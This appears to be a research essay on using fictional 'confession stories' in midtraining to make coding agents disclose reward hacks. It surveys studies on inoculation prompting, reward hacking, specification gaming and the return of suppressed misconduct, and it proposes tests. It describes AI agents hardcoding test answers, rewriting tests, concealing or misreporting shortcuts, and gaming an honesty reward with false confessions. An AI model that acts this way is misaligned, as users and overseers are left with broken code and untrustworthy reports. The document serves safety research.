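Part of the benefit had little to do with the explanation. The experimenters wrote documents in which the special mode made an AI steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, and others in which the mode changed nothing. Together, these documents reduced dangerous advice by an average of 9 percentage points and wider misconduct by 13. The documents about unsafe conduct reduced dangerous advice by about 32 points and wider misconduct by about 20. So the content mattered for dangerous advice, but much of the protection against wider misconduct may come from teaching the model that it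 can behave differently in a marked situation.

Some versions of the dangerous advice were also written in German or Shakespearean English. The models carried these styles into ordinary conversation, but much of the dangerous behaviour did not carry over. This may be the most useful result for confession stories, because it shows that an explanation can limit the spread of the act it covers while something else in the same text still spreads. A story that blames only the shortcut on special circumstances, and presents the message to Dana as normal for Wren, might therefore contain the shortcut and let the disclosure spread. But disclosure could be harder to carry over than German, because the models probably knew German already and writing in it doesn't require admitting anything.

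The method also did well in reinforcement learning, where Jose and Stastny's documents had failed. When training rewarded dangerous advice, models without protection gave it almost every time. In every run, models that had read about a broad mix of unsafe conduct almost never gave it without the marker. Even ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the later training here used the marker, which served as a cue for the explanation while the model learned the bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny's coding prompts contained no such cue. Prompts for later coding tasks would also lack a cue for a confession story's explanation unless the developer edited them to mention the circumstances that the story describes.

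The results also depended on the model. The experimenters tuned the method on a model with 120 billion parameters. It didn't work at 30 billion, and at 550 billion it reduced wider misconduct but had no notable effect on dangerous advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting is much simpler, and it reduced dangerous advice more than any set of documents did after training on examples. A developer who can edit the later prompts therefore has little reason to choose documents for this purpose alone.

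### When the behaviour comes back

An explanation can make a model look safe by teaching it when to misbehave. The prompts in the tests above contained neither the marker nor anything like it. When the experimenters told the same model that it was "in quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word, its rate of dangerous advice rose from 0.21 to 0.51, slightly above the unprotected model's 0.49. The rate rose to 0.38 with "sandbox" mode and 0.43 with "simulation" mode. None of these prompts had produced dangerous advice before the training on dangerous advice, so the model wasn't just following a suggestive instruction.

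*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern after inoculation prompting. The inoculation prompt brought the bad behaviour back, and so did innocent prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could trigger misconduct in a model inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that the problem was smaller when the model trained on examples it had written itself, or on examples that included written reasoning, but neither change eliminated it.

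Diluting the bad examples doesn't solve this either, which matters because confession stories would always be a small part of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in a coding task. In a smaller example, they mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. The model responded normally to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

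For Wren's story, the equivalent of the fishing trip is a stubborn bug, a failing test and a release at six. A developer who tested the trained model on easy tasks might find no extra shortcuts, then see them appear as soon as the model got stuck. The misconduct could also go beyond hardcoding, because the misaligned answers in these experiments were often worse than anything in the training data. This broader misconduct is less certain for confession stories, because Dubiński and colleagues used data that make a model broadly misaligned when it trains on nothing else, and it isn't known whether confession stories would do the same.

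A behaviour can come back in situations that seem different on the surface from the one where it was learned. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small models on bad advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller of the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. Other prompts produced rates in between, and the researchers wanted to know which prompts brought the behaviour back more often.

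Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before it starts to answer, under each test prompt and compared it with the average hidden state during training. They then ranked the prompts by this similarity and by how much misconduct each one produced. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Using similarity in the prompts' wording instead gave a correlation of only 0.67. When the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, similarity in hidden states predicted it about as well as before, but similarity in wording did not predict it.

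These are correlations in one family of models, so they don't prove that the hidden state causes the behaviour to return. But they suggest that an author can't make a story safe just by describing its circumstances in unusual words. A model that has been failing at a task for a long time might enter much the same state as when it read about Wren, even if nobody mentions a release.

### Comparing the three explanations

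The table gives the most likely effect of including each explanation in a story that the model reads in midtraining. None of the entries is based on an experiment with confession stories, so "tested" means only that someone has tested something similar.

| Explanation | Shortcut rate | Disclosure rate | Wider conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was wrong | Some increase (inference) | Largest increase (inference) | Worse if later training rewards hacking (inference) |
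| It was permitted | Increase, and faster learning of hacks (tested in documents) | Little change (inference) | Worse in documents; usually better in the training prompt (both tested) |
| It was out of character under pressure | Little change on easy tasks, increase when the model is stuck (inference from tested cues) | Increase, perhaps mostly when the model is stuck (inference) | Mostly normal, with a risk under similar pressure (inference from tested cues) |

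#### The shortcut was wrong

Calling the shortcut wrong gives Wren something to confess and makes it clear that Wren knows the function is fake. The quiz experiments suggest that this clarity helps honesty spread. It is also true that Dana didn't want the shortcut, so the story teaches the model nothing false about its users.

If hacking spreads into wider misconduct because the model associates it with being a bad AI, a story that condemns the hack should strengthen that association. If the model later learns to hack anyway, in a coding environment with faulty tests, it could come away with a worse view of itself. With well-made tests, the model would hack much less and have less reason to think badly of itself, so the condemnation should be fairly harmless.

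Models may also have trouble learning a story's condemnation of a shortcut. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* mentions negation neglect, the tendency of models to learn a statement from a document but miss the words that deny or restrict it. A model trained on many stories that call hardcoding wrong could learn the hardcoding better than the judgement.

One odd result favours condemnation. Tan and colleagues tried to stop a model from becoming fond of owls when it was trained on data generated by an owl-loving model. A prompt about hating owls worked as an inoculation, while a prompt about loving birds did not. An explanation may only need to bring the behaviour to mind, whether it approves or disapproves. If so, "Wren knew this was cheating", placed before the act, might reduce the push toward the shortcut as much as permission would. But Tan and colleagues call these results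 preliminary, and a liking for owls is very different from reward hacking.

#### The shortcut was permitted

Saying that the shortcut was permitted is the best-tested explanation, but it looks like the worst one for a story. Permission works fairly well as a line in the training prompt, but in Jose and Stastny's documents it made the model quicker to hack and more misaligned afterwards.

Permission also undermines the confession. If Dana has agreed to hardcoded answers, Wren has done what Dana asked, and the hardcoding is no longer a shortcut in the sense used here. Wren's message becomes a routine status report that Dana already expects. A model could learn from this to report permitted hacks and learn nothing about unpermitted ones. One could argue instead that a model with nothing to be ashamed of will speak more freely, and the success of OpenAI's confession training gives that argument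 some support. But that training removed the penalty for admitting a shortcut without approving of the shortcut itself.

A model that reads many such stories might also start acting as if it had permission that nobody gave. Models already respond strongly to hints of permission. Adding a single sentence with such a hint made the coding agents with faulty tests cheat far more often.

#### The shortcut was out of character

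Attributing the shortcut to pressure should make it less surprising to the model, but the shortcut is still unwelcome, so there is still something to confess. It also presents Wren's usual conduct as honest, much as the researcher's notes described the AI's usual conduct as safe.

Its weakness is that nobody can keep bugs and deadlines out of a coding agent's work, and the evidence on returning behaviour suggests that the model would be most likely to take shortcuts when it meets them. An author could choose rarer circumstances, such as a grading system that Wren knows is broken. That should keep the shortcut out of more of the model's ordinary work, but the model might then confess only about broken grading systems, which would be of little use to Dana.

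Pressure has one advantage over rarer circumstances, since the shortcut and the disclosure would at least occur in the same situations. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how often the model already takes shortcuts when it is stuck. If it already hardcodes answers in 40% of such cases and never discloses it, the stories can add few new shortcuts and many disclosures. By the break-even formula, raising disclosure from zero to 60% would offset a 2.5-fold increase in the shortcut rate, which would bring it from 40% to the maximum of 100%. If the model hardcodes in only 2% of those cases, the stories have far more room to do harm, and the same rise in disclosure would no longer offset the added shortcuts once the rate passed 5%.

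On balance, pressure looks like the best explanation to give before the shortcut, and a plain admission that the shortcut was wrong fits best afterwards, in Wren's own message. The pressure comes early enough to weaken the push toward copying the dates. The admission comes too late for that, but it makes clear why Dana needs to know. Condemning the shortcut could still strengthen the link between hacking and being a bad AI, so the message should judge the function, not Wren's character. "I hardcoded the answers they check for" and "Please don't ship this" mostly do this already.

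Permission to take shortcuts is better kept for the prompts of later coding tasks, if the developer controls those prompts and knows that some of the tests are faulty. It could still interfere with the stories there, because a model that has learned to confess unwelcome shortcuts may not confess ones that the prompt calls acceptable. None of these experiments measured whether a model given such a prompt discloses its shortcuts.

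## Writing the stories and limiting the shortcuts in them

An author who worries about the shortcut can leave it out of the story instead of explaining it. Wren could face the same bug and the same six o'clock release without faking anything, because an agent in that position has several honest options.

### Five versions of Wren's story

In the original, Wren takes the shortcut and discloses it. It is the only version that shows an AI admitting to something it chose to do, and what to do once the tests are passing for the wrong reason. It is also the only one in which the main character cheats. The quiz experiments with planted errors are the best evidence on both sides, since the training increased both honesty and wrong answers.

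Wren can also notice the shortcut, decline it and report it:

> The tests used only eleven dates, and Wren saw that eleven stored answers would pass them. But Dana would then ship a parser that broke every leap year. Wren left the tests failing and wrote to Dana. "I couldn't fix the leap-year bug. The tests only check eleven dates, so they'd pass code that doesn't work. Please add more."

A model can learn from this story to admit failure and report weak tests, but it can't learn to own up to a shortcut, because Wren hasn't taken one. The most effective documents that Tice and colleagues tried often had this structure.

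An AI's reasons for declining a shortcut seem to matter more than the fact that it declines. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI with a strong goal could have reached it unethically and didn't. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. So the sentence about what Dana would ship may be the most important in the story.

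In another version, Wren makes an honest mistake and discloses it:

> Wren found a fix, the tests passed, and Wren told Dana the parser was ready. An hour later Wren noticed that the code treated 1900 as a leap year. "I said the parser was ready, but it isn't," Wren wrote. "I got the rule for century years wrong. Please hold it until I've fixed that."

Here an AI still takes back an earlier statement without being asked, even though this makes it look careless. But Wren wasn't trying to gain anything and has little to hide. This is probably the safest kind of admission to train on, since GPT-4.1's error rate hardly rose when Chaurasia and colleagues used mistakes the model really makes.

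Wren can also report another agent's shortcut:

> Wren took over the parser from an agent called Tarn, whose only note read "Tests green. Don't touch." The function returned eleven stored answers. Wren wrote to Dana, "The parser I inherited doesn't work. It just returns the answers the tests check for. I've started on a real fix, but it won't be ready by six."

In this story, a character fully discloses a shortcut that someone else took. The danger is that a model learns to report others' shortcuts but not its own, since reporting others is probably easier. Even after training to admit errors, the models that Chaurasia and colleagues compared rejected wrong answers from other sources far more often than they rejected their own.

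Some evidence suggests that an AI can learn from a dilemma that isn't its own. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user is tempted to break a rule and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as training on about 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation itself. An author could have Tarn ask Wren for advice before faking anything, though the story would again leave out the report afterwards.

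What Tarn is like also matters. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* mixed stories about helpful, polite characters with stories about dismissive ones, and gave each group its own harmless quirk. For example, helpful characters might start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In the same situation, the trained assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The gap was much smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the contrasting characters were instead just as polite but asked for help rather than giving it.

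So a curt, unhelpful Tarn should pass on less of the shortcut than a pleasant one would. Making Tarn human probably wouldn't help, because in early tests stories about AIs were not significantly more influential than stories about people. The model would still learn the shortcut from a curt Tarn. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the assistant showed the dismissive characters' quirk instead, so it had learned both quirks.

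Finally, Wren can ask permission before acting:

> With an hour left, Wren wrote to Dana. "I can't fix the leap-year bug. I could make the tests pass by storing the answers for their eleven dates, but the parser would still be wrong. Do you want that, or should I leave the tests failing?" Dana said to leave them failing and moved the release to Monday.

This is the best outcome for Dana, who can refuse before there is anything to remove. But like the story about declining, it doesn't show an agent what to do once it has already acted. There is also little evidence for it. The instruction that Kutasov and colleagues found most useful for generating good refusals told the AI to leave final decisions to humans, but it also told the AI to be transparent and to oppose deception, so deference may not be what made the instruction useful.

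Dana should usually say no, because agreeing would turn the story into one about permitted shortcuts, with the same problems those stories have. Training on too many of these stories could also make a model ask about everything, as Google DeepMind's examples of asking for clarification did with Gemini.

### Whether the set needs a deliberate shortcut

Stories about declining and asking should mostly lower the shortcut rate, *s*, while the original confession story should mostly raise the disclosure rate, *d*. Lowering *s* reduces the total harm whatever *k* is. Suppose stories about declining cut shortcuts by a third, roughly as much as the refusals without reasons cut misconduct. Undisclosed shortcuts would also fall by a third. For a model that discloses 20% of its shortcuts, confession stories would have to raise that to about 47%, without adding any shortcuts, to reduce undisclosed shortcuts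 as much.

With this approach, the model's restraint may not last. Turpin and colleagues trained a model to ignore misleading cues, but once reinforcement learning rewarded following them, it followed nearly all of them and almost never admitted it. The habit of admitting cues survived the same training. A developer who expects some faulty tests in later training therefore needs the model to keep disclosing shortcuts even after it stops avoiding them.

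Stories about honest mistakes might teach that habit, which would be convenient. Li and colleagues found that a model that practiced admitting wrong quiz answers also admitted to hidden objectives as a result, so practice in admitting a wrong leap-year rule might lead a model to admit to a hardcoded function.

This inference is weak, mainly because the quiz errors weren't honest mistakes. GPT-4.1 could answer the questions correctly but was trained to give false answers and then admit it, which is closer to Wren's original story than to the story about 1900. When Chaurasia and colleagues used honest mistakes instead, most of the effect on honesty elsewhere disappeared.

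Two other differences weaken the inference further. The model's hidden objectives came from its instructions, and Li and colleagues warn that the results might not hold for objectives learned in training, which is how a model would pick up a habit of hardcoding. The model also made its admissions when questioned, while Wren writes to Dana unprompted. Stories about honest mistakes are still worth including because they seem nearly harmless, but a developer shouldn't count on them to make a model confess to something it chose to do.

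In the most sensible set of stories, the agent probably declines, asks or admits failure in most of them and has actually cheated in only a few. This is a judgement, and it depends on how much harm those few stories can do.

### How many shortcuts to show

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. It uses a coding task based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns both. It can solve the puzzle honestly, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while the experimenters separately check whether it solved the original puzzle.

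Khalifa and colleagues first had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 worked solutions as training examples for smaller models. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally cheated, for example by making the test always return "True". The researchers kept all 15,599 solutions that passed, as is common practice. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, were cheats that nobody had asked for.

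Of eight open models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. When the others first trained on o4-mini's solutions, they hardly cheated immediately afterwards, but began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary random sampling.

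The cheats in the fine-tuning examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

Some models cheated less than others. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated on fewer than 20% of problems. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training might explain this, but they didn't test it. A developer can't assume that a result from one model family will hold for another.

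They then varied the proportion of cheats in sets of 2,000 examples, using three smaller models. The table shows roughly how often each model cheated once its rate levelled off during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% of examples were cheats | 10% or 20% were cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

All three models started cheating later when 5% of the training solutions were cheats than when the share was higher, and the two Qwen models also ended up cheating less. Llama-3.2-3B, which had not learned to cheat from the original set, did so at every share tested. But the comparison did not include a set without cheats, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had cheated on about 60% of problems after reinforcement learning alone. For that model, training on mostly honest solutions may have reduced cheating more than the included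 cheats increased it.

Because every set was the same size, a larger share of cheats also meant a larger number, so this comparison can't show which one matters. Llama-3.2-3B mostly didn't learn to cheat from about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but it did from 100 among 2,000. This suggests that the share matters more than the number, at least for small models, but the larger set also gave the model much more training in solving the puzzles, which could explain the difference.

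#### What the agent does when it is stuck

The 1.2% figure understates how common cheating was among the examples in which o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the solutions that passed the test, which removed every case in which o4-mini failed honestly. In all the remaining examples where it failed to solve the puzzle, it cheated. The models may have learned to cheat whenever they can't solve a puzzle, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

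In the *Story Imprinting* stories about insults, too, harmful advice was rare in the set as a whole but followed every insult.

This suggests counting shortcuts as a share of the stories in which an agent is stuck. If Wren cheats in 50 stories and 5,000 others show agents having pleasant conversations, a model trained on the set still learns that stuck agents cheat. The other stories need the same hard bug, failing test and deadline, but with Wren declining, asking or reporting failure. No experiment has tested this kind of contrast in stories, but the recommendation follows fairly directly from how the two datasets worked.

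Mixing in unrelated text is a less reliable way to weaken the lesson. *Story Imprinting* found that simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chat data. Habits passed on much more weakly when a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, was trained on stories mixed with text like its pretraining data. Midtraining is more like the second case, but there is no reason to think that mixing in other text would weaken the shortcut without also weakening the disclosure.

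Confession stories also differ from o4-mini's solutions in ways that should make them less dangerous. The solutions demonstrated shortcuts in the assistant's own voice without disclosing them, on the same task that reinforcement learning then rewarded. A story comes earlier in training, is about someone else, and ends with a confession. So we can't use the experiment to set a safe number of shortcuts for stories, but it does show that even a small share can be unsafe. A cautious developer would start with stories that contain no completed shortcuts and add a few only if stories without them fail to raise disclosure.

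### How much detail to give

The cheating examples seem to have taught a method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's cheats, rewrote the test almost every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without examples, left the test alone and changed the target instead. The models' different sizes could also explain the difference, but copying is the most likely explanation because rewriting the test was one of o4-mini's methods.

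Leaving out the method might stop a model from learning that particular trick, but the tendency to cheat can still spread to other tricks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard set, and the models cheated much as Wren did, by writing in the answers that the visible tests checked for. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages. An AI judge classified the solutions and agreed with human reviewers reasonably well, though not perfectly.

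EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar spread in a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the remaining ones more often whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

A good rule, though still a judgement, is to include only shortcuts that any coding model already knows. This allows hardcoding answers but excludes unusual ways to interfere with a grading program, which the model might first learn from the story. Even for hardcoding, the narration doesn't need to describe Wren opening the test file and copying the dates.

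The disclosure should describe the act plainly, with enough detail for Dana to know what is fake and where to find it. Li and colleagues found that models answered questions about hidden objectives more honestly than questions about harm. They suspect that models are reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe", though another possible reason is that some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. A model can therefore probably learn to say "I hardcoded the answers" more easily than "I behaved unsafely", and the first is more useful to Dana.

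### How to divide the words

The original story spends 67 words on the shortcut and what leads up to it, and 38 on the disclosure. An author can reverse this by starting later:

> Wren had spent two hours trying and failing to fix the leap-year bug, and had faked a pass because the release was due at six. Before closing the ticket, Wren wrote to Dana: "The parser's tests pass, but only because I hardcoded the answers they check for. The parser still gets leap years wrong, and I don't know why yet. Please don't ship it. The fake function is in my last change, and I'm taking it out now. The tests should cover more dates, or the same trick would work again." Dana pulled the parser from the release and asked another engineer to look at the bug.

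In the revised story, 22 words cover the shortcut and the pressure that led to it, and 65 cover the disclosure. The step-by-step account of how Wren took the shortcut is gone. The pressure still comes first, where it can make the shortcut less surprising, and the story still shows an agent with passing tests and a shortcut to admit.

No experiment has varied this proportion. The argument for it is that a model has fewer chances to learn the shortcut when fewer words describe it. But a model learns little from words it can already predict, so padding Wren's message with regret would probably achieve little, and each added sentence should tell Dana something new.

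### Reasons and feelings

Narrating reasons has better support than most of these choices, because adding reasons to the refusals made a large difference. That evidence comes from chat transcripts about blackmail and similar misconduct, so it supports giving Wren some reason for telling Dana more strongly than it supports any particular reason. Concern for the people who rely on the parser is a good reason, but "Dana would have found out anyway" is a poor one because it gives the model no reason to disclose a shortcut that nobody would find.

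A model can learn a preference from characters' feelings even if no character states them. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters always gave good help with spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through their body language that they enjoyed or disliked the work. The trained assistant then had to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional-support tasks. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy them, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which the characters seemed to dislike them. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

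A line such as "Wren relaxed as the eleven tests turned green" could therefore make faking a pass more attractive to the model, even in a story that ends with a confession. If Wren always dreads writing to Dana, the model might also learn to avoid disclosure. It seems better for Wren to feel some unease about the fake function and none about telling the truth. However, the experiment measured stated preferences, and a preference for spreadsheets is very different from a willingness to confess.

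### Consequences

How Dana should respond is mostly a matter of judgement. A story's ending shows the model what confession leads to, and the documents that Hu and colleagues used suggest that models can learn from such information about incentives. If Dana praises Wren for confessing, and agents who merely report failure get no such praise, cheating and then confessing looks like the best option. If Dana shuts Wren down, the model has a reason not to confess.

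OpenAI avoided both problems in its confession training by rewarding confessions for honesty alone. A story can do the same by having Dana believe the message and act on it, while Wren gains nothing from the faked function. In the shorter version, Dana pulls the parser and gives the bug to someone else. Wren isn't punished or celebrated, and the work still needs doing. Across the set of stories, agents who admit failure without cheating should do at least as well as Wren.

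### Masking the shortcut

An author who wants to narrate the shortcut at length can mask that passage from the loss. The evidence is mixed, since masking worked for toxic comments but removed most of the benefit in the quiz data. The successful masking in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* covered only a marker and left the bad conduct in the loss.

Masking would make little difference in the shorter version of Wren's story, because it would cover only the words "had faked a pass". It would matter more in a story that follows Wren through the two hours before the release, where the best sentences to mask are those in which Wren builds the fake function. The failed attempts to fix the bug can stay in the loss because they are honest work, and the whole message to Dana should stay too.

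## Testing a set of stories before using it

The evidence on confession stories is all indirect, so a developer who wants to use them should first test their effect directly. The developer would train several copies of one model, each on different stories, give every copy the same tasks, and count the shortcuts and the disclosures. The hard parts are choosing the comparisons and counting disclosures fairly.

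### Six sets of training data

Every copy should start from the same model, train on the same number of tokens and go through the same later training. An author can keep the stories comparable by writing each premise once (the bug, the deadline, Dana) and giving it a different ending in each set.

| Training set | What Wren does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | Nothing; the model reads ordinary documents | The starting point |
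| Neutral stories | Fixes the bug and closes the ticket | Against no stories: the effect of reading about AI agents at all |
| Shortcut disclosed | Hardcodes the dates and tells Dana | Against neutral stories: the whole effect of confession stories |
| Shortcut concealed | Hardcodes the dates and tells Dana the parser is ready | Against shortcut disclosed: the effect of the confession, since the shortcut passage is identical |
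| Shortcut declined | Leaves the tests failing and says so | Against shortcut disclosed: the effect of showing a completed shortcut |
| Honest mistake disclosed | Gets the century rule wrong and takes back the earlier report | Against shortcut disclosed: whether the admitted act has to be deliberate |

The concealed set helps distinguish the copying hypothesis from the character hypothesis, and nobody should deploy a model trained on it. A developer who can test only three sets should probably keep the neutral, disclosed and declined ones, because the practical choice is usually between confession stories and stories about declining. A developer who plans to use a mixture should train a separate copy of the model on it, since the mixture's effect may differ from the sum of the effects of the pure sets.

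### Tasks that offer a shortcut

The test tasks must make a shortcut tempting and easy to detect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two existing collections, one of programming-contest problems and the other of real bugs in open-source software. A model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single expected answer changes, so a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. In the other, the original test stays and a second test requires a different answer to the same question. The agent is instructed to put the specification ahead of the tests, so any solution that passes uses a shortcut.

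The wording of those instructions can greatly change how often an agent cheats. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory contest problems under a loose prompt, but on 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. Letting it flag a task for human attention also cut its cheating rate on the software bugs from 54% to 9%. A developer should therefore settle on one prompt before the comparison starts, and choose one that keeps the cheating rate well away from both 0% and 100%. The agent needs a final report in which it can disclose a shortcut, but an explicit option to stop or flag the task may leave too few shortcuts to study.

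In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran newer models on 20 small Python tasks built the same way, with one of five tests contradicting the specification. Each model made 120 attempts. The undisclosed rates below are calculated from their counts, treating only clear explanations of the conflict as disclosure.

| Model | Shortcut rate | Disclosure rate | Undisclosed rate |
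|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen and Kimi took the same number of shortcuts, but Qwen left four times as many undisclosed. So how often a model takes shortcuts doesn't determine how often it discloses them.

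However, some of the cheating on these tasks may have been a reasonable guess about an unclear instruction. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no model cheated in 280 attempts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes contradictory tests, because they can lead an agent to repair the tests and openly report it. Its own tasks look possible to complete and clearly call for honest work, but each contains a planted clue that leads to the answer. For example, an agent asked to work out where a photograph was taken can find a file containing the coordinates.

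Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the contradictory Python tasks but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks in *CheatBench*, so a test limited to code could easily miss an effect of the stories. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers eight further settings, five of which don't involve code. In one especially suitable setting, the agent has to summarize an article, but the file is empty and a loose automatic check will accept any text in the right format. The agent can invent a summary or report that the file is empty.

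Wren's situation differs from all of these because Wren's tests were correct but too few. A developer should add some hard but solvable problems, each with a handful of visible tests and a larger hidden set. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones might be hardcoded or merely wrong, so someone has to read the code to tell which.

Every copy of the model must also run in the same software, which supplies its tools and returns their results. Phan and colleagues found that switching Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own software to a general-purpose alternative raised its average cheating rate from 42% to 97%. A set of stories could not plausibly have anywhere near as large an effect.

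Impossible tasks can also be dangerous to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an external service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises cybersecurity evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable and to seal the test environment from the internet. Sealing the environment is more important when a developer uses unsolvable tasks on purpose, because the first safeguard isn't available.

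### What counts as a disclosure

A program can detect most shortcuts on contradictory tasks by restoring the original tests and running the agent's code. Deciding whether the agent disclosed a shortcut takes more judgement. In one of Ozer and Nti's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made its temperature converter satisfy a faulty test and reported that it had preserved the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". Few readers would learn from this that the converter gives a wrong answer. Counting partial disclosures like this one raises the share of shortcuts the model disclosed from 18% to 61%.

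For Dana's purposes, a disclosure should state what the agent did and that the result isn't what she asked for. The developer should write this standard down before seeing any results. Searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading the reports. Ozer and Nti had planned to use a keyword search, but it flagged only 95 reports, while two AI judges agreed that 259 disclosed the conflict at least partly. AI judges also need to be checked against hand-labelled reports.

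The judge should score the message to the user, even when the model's private reasoning is available. According to *Why do models task game*, models often misreport their work without any sign in their reasoning that they plan to deceive. The reasoning may contain little more than "Let me summarize what I've done."

A test should also count volunteered disclosures separately from answers to a direct question. *ALEval* ran six models on 103 contradictory contest problems and asked those that passed whether they had reward hacked. Three models cheated on more than three quarters of the problems, and they admitted it in all but one case. Confession stories could hardly improve on that rate of admission, so any benefit should appear in unprompted reports like Wren's.

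#### False confessions

A model can also confess to shortcuts it never took, so the experiment needs tasks with sound tests, where the developer can count how often a model that worked honestly says it took a shortcut. Without these tasks, a model that confesses every time would simply get a perfect disclosure rate.

This is a realistic failure. Anthropic reports that during reinforcement learning, its Mythos Preview model added excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training because of this and other signs of reward hacking. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of how to detect cheating in code, found a similar problem when it penalized models according to their own reports of cheating. Those reports gave honest solutions that passed the tests an average cheating score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from a detector based on behaviour.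 The self-reported score rose to 0.37 with further training.

Honest failure also needs its own category. The grading rule in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) counts a general attempt to meet the specification as honest, even if it is slow or wrong, as long as the agent submits it. A message such as "this still fails two tests" is then a good report, not a confession or a false report.

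### The selection problem

Even with perfect judging, the disclosure rate is a flawed measure because it covers only the shortcuts a model took, and training on stories may change which ones it takes.

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, a model takes 60 trivial shortcuts, such as skipping an optional check, and discloses 54 of them. It also takes 40 serious ones, such as rewriting a test, and discloses 4. Its overall disclosure rate is 58%. After training on confession stories, it takes 100 more trivial shortcuts and discloses 90 of them. The overall rate rises to 74%, though the model is no more likely to disclose either kind, and the number of undisclosed shortcuts rises from 42 to 52.

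Stories about AIs declining to take shortcuts could mislead in the opposite direction, by making the model look much less candid than it is. If the stories eliminated the trivial shortcuts but not the serious ones, the disclosure rate would fall from 58% to 10%, even though the number of undisclosed shortcuts had fallen from 42 to 36.

In symbols, the disclosure rate is

d = Σ wⱼdⱼ

where wⱼ is the share of the model's shortcuts that are of kind j, and dⱼ is the share of that kind that it discloses. The developer wants to know whether the stories raised the dⱼ, but they can change the wⱼ too. The shortcut rate and the undisclosed rate don't have this problem, because both are shares of all tasks.

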